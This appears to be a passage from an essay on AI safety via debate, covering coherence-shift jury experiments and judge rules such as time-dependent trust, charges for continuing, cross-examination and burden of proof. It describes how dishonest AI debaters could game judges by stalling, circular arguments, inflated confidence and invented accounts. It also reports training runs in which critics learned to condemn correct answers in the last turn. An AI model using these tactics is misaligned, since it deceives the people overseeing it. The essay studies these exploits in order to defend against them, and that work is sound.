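Before they heard of the lawsuit, 54 students rated similar points about unconnected people and companies. They then read the case, with one argument from each side on every point, gave a verdict and rated the points again. Ratings ran from −5 to 5, and positive numbers in the table mean agreement with Quest. The table leaves out six students who changed sides partway through.

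| | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by those who found for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Average rating by those who found for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Significant positive correlations among the points and the verdict, out of 21 | 2 | 20 |

At first, a student's opinion on one point was only weakly related to their opinion on another. By the end, students who agreed with Quest on one point tended to agree with it on the rest. The case was close, with verdicts split 26 to 22, but three quarters of the students chose one of the top two levels of confidence on a five-point scale.

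The students might have shifted their ratings to justify a decision they had already made. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked for their ratings in the meantime. These ratings had already shifted about as far as they would by the end. These students had stated which way they were leaning, so some may privately have made up their minds, but six of the 30 later changed sides.

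In another experiment, 64 students read different accounts of Smith's past. When the account gave him a record of unscrupulous manipulation, 78% decided in favor of Quest, compared with 28% when it gave him a record of honest criticism. The information was meant to bear only on his motive, but it also changed ratings of whether the message was well-founded, what caused the collapse and whether he had broken the rule.

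Some of this shift could be reasonable, since a dishonest man's defence deserves less trust. Holyoak and Simon compared statistical models of the two explanations and found that spreading coherence fitted better. The clearest test is opinions on internet regulation and the newspaper comparison, because Smith's past is irrelevant to both. Those ratings moved in the expected direction, but the final differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. Simon and colleagues (2004) say the shift reached even inferences unrelated to the one the experimenters had changed. The original results support this better for the ratings taken together than for either of these two points alone.

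Later work found similar patterns. In three studies of civil cases, *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* found that mock jurors who felt more contempt, disgust or outrage towards a defendant also rated unrelated evidence more harshly. Psychologists have also found that people change how much they trust weather forecasts, or clues to a city's size, to fit the answer they are starting to favour.

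Shifts like these undermine the independence that agreement needs to count as evidence. Suppose three points favour each side, and each would double the odds for its side if the judge considered it alone, so the evidence is evenly balanced. If a slight initial leaning makes the judge treat the three points on the favoured side as tripling the odds and the other three as multiplying them by only 1.5, the odds become 27 to 3.375, or 8 to 1. The judge is now 89% sure without having seen any new evidence. An investigator may be able to discover that witnesses copied one another, but here the dependence arises in the judge's own mind and can occur even when the sources are independent.

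The judges would also find it hard to notice this. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their original ratings, the answers had moved towards their current opinions. In the experiment about Smith's past, students who found for him remembered an average rating of −0.81, but their actual average had been −0.34. Anyone who wants to know how much a debate changed a judge's mind therefore has to record the judge's opinion beforehand.

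Several judges who decide separately might reveal a close case by splitting, as the students did. But they could all shift the same way if they shared an initial leaning. Before they saw the case in the first experiment, students who later found for Quest rated internet regulation 1.96 on average, compared with −1.09 for those who later found for Smith. A debater who knew that most judges favoured regulation could build a case around that point. Holyoak and Simon wrote short, matched arguments for both sides, so their students never faced a debater who looked for such leanings to exploit.

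### Attempts to reduce the effect

Warnings seem to do little to stop people from distorting new evidence to fit their existing beliefs. *Diverging Decisions* describes research in which mock jurors in civil and criminal cases did this even after warnings and judicial instructions not to, and did it more when they were confident in the verdict they were leaning towards. The paper also questions whether asking jurors for reasons would help, because the same bias can shape the reasons, especially if jurors give them after the verdict.

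Hearing the other side is not enough either, since the students in the Quest case read an opposing argument on every point. Telling judges to consider the opposite might do more if it made them build the other side's case themselves. An opposing debater may not have the same effect.

Changing when people give their judgements has clearer effects. *Judging facts, judging norms* cites a study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act, though this does not necessarily mean their verdicts were more accurate. In other juror experiments, people who gave a single judgement at the end behaved as the story model predicts, while those who gave one after each block of evidence adjusted their opinion step by step. Irving and colleagues suggested asking debate judges for their opinion at several points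 to see whether it settles, but this may also change how the judges decide.

Jurors face a related problem when they are told to ignore inadmissible evidence, and research suggests that explaining why they should ignore it helps. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* reports an earlier finding that conviction rates fell when jurors heard a substantive reason for excluding the evidence instead of a procedural one. Similarly, a debater who objects that a claim is circular might do better by also showing how the claim could be false.

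In Holyoak and Simon's first set of ratings, the students' opinions on different points were mostly unrelated, because they had not yet seen how the points fitted into a case. As another safeguard, a debate's organisers could therefore ask someone who has not read the debate to judge the last claim alone. This would be easy with a language model as judge, because they could give the claim to a fresh copy and compare its rating with that of a copy that had read the whole debate. The difference would show how much the rest of the debate had moved the rating, though some of the movement could be legitimate, for example if the debate had explained what an ambiguous term meant.

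## What a judge can do when an argument does not reach a checkable claim

When a debate produces nothing to check, the judge still has to decide, even knowing that a coherent story can mislead. The 2018 proposal left the judge's instructions open, and in 2020 Demski asked what they should be. In Demski's example, the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. An honest debater can use the halving method from the prime-counting debate, but Demski found that none of three obvious instructions rewards this.

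- **Choose the answer that seems most likely to be true.** By the end, the judge has checked one small sum, and every other total comes from a debater who may be lying. A judge who simply trusts the first debater has no reason to punish its lies.
- **Accept every statement that nobody refutes.** This gives the win to whoever speaks last.
- **Rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood.** The safest course is then to say very little. In Demski's imagined exchange, one debater says the total is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41, and so gives the judge two more figures that could be wrong.

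### Trust that depends on the time left

Christiano answered that the judge's trust in an unchallenged statement should depend on how many rounds remain. If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and neither side challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended all its statements in a debate of N rounds.

Suppose a debater states a total for 500 of the numbers. If the total is false, the opponent needs eight more splits to reach a pair that the judge can add. The opponent's silence is good evidence that the total is correct if eight rounds are left, but almost no evidence if only two are left, because a liar could then have stated the same total without risk of being caught.

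Christiano admitted that the assumption is false early in training. Even later, a judge can infer from silence only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. Christiano thought the main open research question was how much a judge can infer from the fact that a statement would survive N rounds.

The rule makes circular arguments unattractive. In the last round, "X because Y and Z" should persuade only a judge who already finds Y, Z and the inference plausible. If the judge is unsure about them, that uncertainty carries back up to the original claim.

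Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end can save indefensible statements for the last turn. Ending at a random moment would expose every statement to the same expected scrutiny, but Christiano thought debate would not work that way. In the training runs described in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, some critics did learn to exploit a known ending. They called a solution apparently correct in their first reply and condemned it in their last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The paper suggests that both sides could make their final statements at the same time.

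### A charge for continuing

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had a fixed procedure for debates between people:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims.
2. Each objects to the other's claims, or to the step from those claims to the conclusion.
3. Each concedes or contests every objection.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the number of rounds left falls by one.
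5. When no rounds or no contested objections remain, the judge decides the last round, and that decision settles the whole debate.

If the debaters stopped early because they had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume the objections were probably sound. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was not quite right. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, and an opponent may concede a poor objection because it makes little difference.

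A dishonest debater could also keep steering the debate back to the same question. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by asking each debater, at the end of a round, whether it would give up a small part of its score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it chooses the next subject. If both will, one is picked at random to choose.

The judge should trust a disputed claim only if its defender can trace it to something checkable, according to a 2020 online discussion of the charge. Under this rule, the honest debater's best reply depends on what the opponent does.

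| The dishonest debater | The honest debater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a claim that has a short, sound argument | Pays until the judge can check something | The honest debater wins, less the charges |
| Relies on a circle or an endless chain and will not pay | Gives a different answer and does not pay | The judge trusts neither answer |
| Pays to continue along the circle or chain | Keeps to the different answer | The dishonest debater keeps paying, never reaches a checkable claim, and loses |

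An answer supported only by an endless chain therefore does no better than one with no support. It loses to an answer with a finite argument and draws with an unsupported answer.

The size of the penalty for each round affects how long a debater will keep arguing. Suppose a win is worth one point more than a draw. If the penalty is 0.02 points, defending a claim for more than 50 rounds is not worthwhile, so a true claim that needs 60 rounds goes undefended. If the penalty is 0.001 points, a debater could argue in circles for hundreds of rounds and still score higher than by losing.

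### Questioning a saved copy

In these protocols, a debater cross-examines an earlier version of the opponent. The organisers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the other debater can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it cannot fit its answer to the attack. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and the questioner can choose which answer to show the judge.

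In the debate about primes up to 20, the dishonest debater said there were two primes "between 5 and 10". Under questioning, the copy said the range excluded 5 and included 10. That made the count false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. Including 5 would have made the count correct, but 5 would then have been counted in two ranges, and the honest debater could have attacked the addition.

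The same method works on the iceberg debate, where the dishonest debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg". Once a copy chooses one meaning, the honest debater knows which step to attack. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction, and if they avoid the question, the judge can see that too.

Cross-examination can also be abused. A reader of the report pointed out that, in a version for teams of people, someone could ask a question so obscure that two honest teammates would answer it differently. The judge should therefore ignore a contradiction that makes no difference to the disputed claim.

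### Arguing for ignorance

Some questions are too hard to settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by saying so, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could safely answer "nobody can tell" to every question.

One example is a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who wins a long board game with perfect play. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to show the winner. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, 100 moves were enough. If he fails, Alice has made her case. The judge cannot check who would win the full game but can check whether it ended within 100 moves.

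The existence of some very long games is not enough to support Alice's plea. The plea fails if Bob can always force a short win, because he can then avoid the long games. In the holiday example, Alice might plead that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat this plea, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska puts in doubt.

The organisers would notice if debaters said they did not know so often that the method became useless. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater answers confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent cannot prove that it should have.

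### How courts stop the questions

A lawyer can always ask a witness "How do you know?", so the regress of reasons can arise in any trial. Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful comparison because experts in court have to explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. Courts have rules about who loses when the reasons run out, even though they have no theory of where reasons end.

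The side with the burden of proof loses unless its evidence meets the standard of proof. In a common-law criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A court can therefore decide a case even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

A presumption lets a court treat something as true until somebody produces evidence against it. At common law, a person who has not been heard from for seven years is traditionally presumed dead. Courts also accept without proof facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as which day of the week a date fell on. In England, a defendant who pleads self-defence must point to some evidence of it before the prosecution has to disprove it. This rule resembles the default-and-challenge view, on which a challenger needs a specific reason for doubt.

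Rules of evidence shorten the chain. Witnesses normally must have perceived what they testify about, and the rule against hearsay generally keeps out second-hand reports. To find out whether a snake had escaped from the zoo, a court would call the curator who looked into the cage, not the neighbour who heard about it from the police. In the United States, federal judges can also exclude relevant evidence if the time it would waste substantially outweighs its value as proof.

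Once a court case has ended and the appeals are over, the same parties normally cannot reopen the same claim, even if another witness might still turn up. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final.

The judge in a debate should be able to answer "not established" as well as "true" or "false". If the judge marks every unproved claim as false, the debaters learn in training to deny claims that may well be true. Courts also separate unproved from false, since a verdict of "not guilty" means that the prosecution did not prove its case and doesn't find the defendant innocent.

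*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) considers competitive debating, including American policy debate, as a source of rules that could counter attempts to game a protocol. Such rules would need careful selection. Competitive debating penalizes debaters who leave any opposing argument unanswered, so an AI debater under that rule could win by making more arguments than its opponent has time to answer.

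### A path that ends in a checkable claim

When a debate reaches something the judge can check, the judge should check it and then ask how far the original answer depends on it. Some protocols account for this dependence by sampling sub-claims according to how sensitive the answer is to them. A debater whose answer depends on a claim that fails the check should lose. If the claim passes, the debater who attacked it should lose.

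A dishonest debater can exploit the rule by finding a harmless slip in a long, otherwise sound argument. Barnes and Christiano's rules contain a partial remedy. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. They added it to deal with claims that are each true but misleading together. An honest debater could also use it to show that a slip makes no difference.

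A dishonest debater can also exploit the judge by overstating confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09 points. This scoring still requires someone to find out whether the claim is true.

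### A path that returns to an earlier claim

A question about 100 + 100 can become a question about 2 × 100, which can become a question about 100 + 100 again. Each step is reasonable, and a person who saw only one step would not notice the circle. A debate judge sees every step, so the opponent can point to both places where 100 + 100 appears.

When an argument is circular, the judge should ask what supports the premise other than the conclusion. For example, calling cloud-chamber tracks signs of electrons assumes that electrons exist, but the tracks would still be evidence for them. If the debater offers no such support, the judge should return to the confidence they had before hearing the argument, and the debater should lose the point. The judge should not become more confident in the opponent's answer merely because this argument failed.

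The obvious way to exploit the rule is to reword the claim when it returns. Cross-examination may help, because the opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater whether the two wordings mean the same thing. If the copy says they do, the judge can see that the argument is circular; otherwise, the debater has to defend a difference between them. This test won't catch a circle with more steps than the debate has rounds, and the judge then has to treat it as an argument that has run out of time.

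False accusations of circularity are a risk too, so the accuser should have to show where the later claim supports the earlier one.

### A path that outruns the time limit

The judge should consider how many more rounds the argument needs and whether they could change the answer. In a chain of uncertain reasons, the remaining steps may be able to shift the probability by only a percentage point or two, in which case the judge can decide without them. If the remaining steps could reverse the answer, the judge should rule that the debater who needs the unfinished argument has not established it. If the opponent said at the start that the question was too deep, and this turned out to be right, the opponent should win.

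The main exploit is stalling, in which a debater who is about to lose forces a draw by prolonging the argument until time runs out. Barnes and colleagues listed this among their unsolved problems, and one of their physics trials shows how easily it can happen. Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The honest argument was that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to conclude that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

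A judge might well have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, which was simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that preference, because two large arguments are harder to weigh against each other when the subject is less familiar.

Making draws as bad as losses for both sides would hurt honest debaters, whose opponents could dispute every step until time ran out. A better rule might follow the English civil courts, which usually order the losing side to pay much of the winner's costs. If a debater reaches a checkable claim and turns out to be right about it, the organisers could refund its charge for continuing. An honest debater with a long but finite argument would then pay little, while a debater on an endless chain would never get a refund. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would not help in the case of the pipes, where the honest side did not know which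 step to pursue.

A debater that is behind may also create confusion because it has little to lose, just as a losing Go player may start a large fight. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores could discourage this, because a desperate move that made the expected result worse would then count against the debater. Extra rounds helped protect the judge in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, so shorter debates are not a full answer either.

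### A consistent case with no outside check

Suppose an AI research project has failed, and the two debaters give opposite accounts of why. Both accounts fit every record the judge has seen. The judge should ask what one account predicts that the other does not, and check that prediction against records neither debater chose. If such records exist, the judge has a claim to check, as in an ordinary debate.

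If they do not, the judge should return to their starting probability and record the matter as not established. For practical purposes, the side with the burden of proof then loses. The organisers have to assign that burden before the debate, because a judge who assigned it afterwards could be swayed by which side told the better story.

A dishonest debater can make an ungrounded account look grounded by adding facts that the judge can check but that also fit the opposing account, such as dates and file names. For each fact, the judge should ask how likely that fact would be if the debater's account were false. Questioning separate copies of the debater and making debaters commit to an account in advance can help, but neither catches a false account that every copy learned in training.

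The rule also lets a liar block an honest account that is hard to check. The liar only has to invent an equally consistent rival, and the judge will set both aside. The liar doesn't win the debate this way, but it succeeds if its aim was to stop people from acting on the honest account.

### What a strict rule costs

A judge who accepts only arguments that end in a checkable claim will reject a lot of nonsense, but also much of what experts know from long experience.

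Suppose an AI system warns that a bridge cable will fail within a month. The warning is based on patterns across millions of sensor readings, which the system cannot reduce to steps an engineer could follow. The judge may still be able to check the system's record. If 180 of its last 200 warnings were right, the judge has grounds for about 90% confidence in this one without understanding the reasons for it. US federal courts may likewise consider the known error rate of an expert witness's method.

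How useful a track record is depends on how closely its cases match the new one. This cable may be of a new type, or the debater may have left its failures out of the record. For some questions, such as whether an AI system would betray its developers if it had the chance, there may be no record.

A different difficulty arises when a claim rests on many weak signs. Suppose the odds of the claim start out even, and eight independent signs each multiply them by 1.5. Each sign alone would raise the probability to only 60%, but together they raise it to 96%. A judge who required each sign alone to make the claim 90% likely would reject all eight. The judge therefore has to apply the standard of proof to the conclusion rather than to each sign.

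Rejecting a claim can also be the dangerous choice. If the judge finds the warning about the cable "not established" and the bridge stays open, people may die. Let A be the cost of acting on the claim if it is false, and R the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting is better when the probability of the claim is above

A / (A + R)

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes A ten times R, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If a bridge collapse would be 99 times as bad as closing the bridge unnecessarily, the threshold for closing it is 1%. Evidence of the same strength could therefore be too weak for a conviction but far more than enough to close a bridge.

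The burden of proof should depend on what people will do with the answer. On safety questions, it will often fall on whoever says that something is safe. But a dishonest debater could then block any project by inventing dangers. The English rule on self-defence suggests requiring a debater who raises a danger to point to some specific evidence of it before the other side has to answer.

Kenton and colleagues deliberately put a heavy burden on the debater who proposes a solution. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The critic is even allowed to lie, since only the proposer's first answer will be used after training. They consider this conservative because the proposer's solution has to survive whatever the critic says.

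The July 2026 training runs show that a heavy burden can make a judge's verdicts less accurate. Critics learned to condemn correct solutions in strong language, calling them "not sufficient as a proof", and the judge rejected more and more of them. The proposed solutions nevertheless kept improving. Too heavy a burden may therefore do little harm when the verdict is used only as a training reward, but anyone who relied on the verdicts would have rejected good answers. The researchers suggest heavily penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious.

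### Coherentist and infinitist objections

A coherentist can object that no claim is checkable by itself. A judge who checks a photograph or a laboratory record relies on a whole body of beliefs about cameras and laboratories. The strict rule would then favour whichever debater agrees with what the judge already believes, and the judge would never consider a true account that conflicted with those beliefs.

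The objection is right about how judges check things. But the rule requires only a claim that the judge can settle without relying on the debaters, and that claim can still depend on the judge's other beliefs. The judge's beliefs about cameras may be wrong, but neither debater made them up to win this debate. A coherentist judge who compared two whole accounts would have to take most of each account from the debater who wrote it. The objection does support changing the rule so that the judge is willing to doubt a check when the checked claim conflicts with several others that the judge has checked separately.

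The infinitist objects that the stopping point is arbitrary. If a debate ends after ten rounds because the organisers chose that number, the losing debater might have had a good eleventh reason. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the debater's claim as unsupported just because the debate ended.

Christiano's instruction already allows for part of this, since it makes the judge's trust in a statement depend on how much questioning the statement could have faced. "Not established in ten rounds" is also a modest verdict, and the organisers can reopen the question with a higher limit if the stakes justify it. But they should first ask for some sign that the extra rounds would bring the argument closer to something the judge can check. Another reason from a debater is not enough, because the debater defending 2 + 2 = 5 can always give one.
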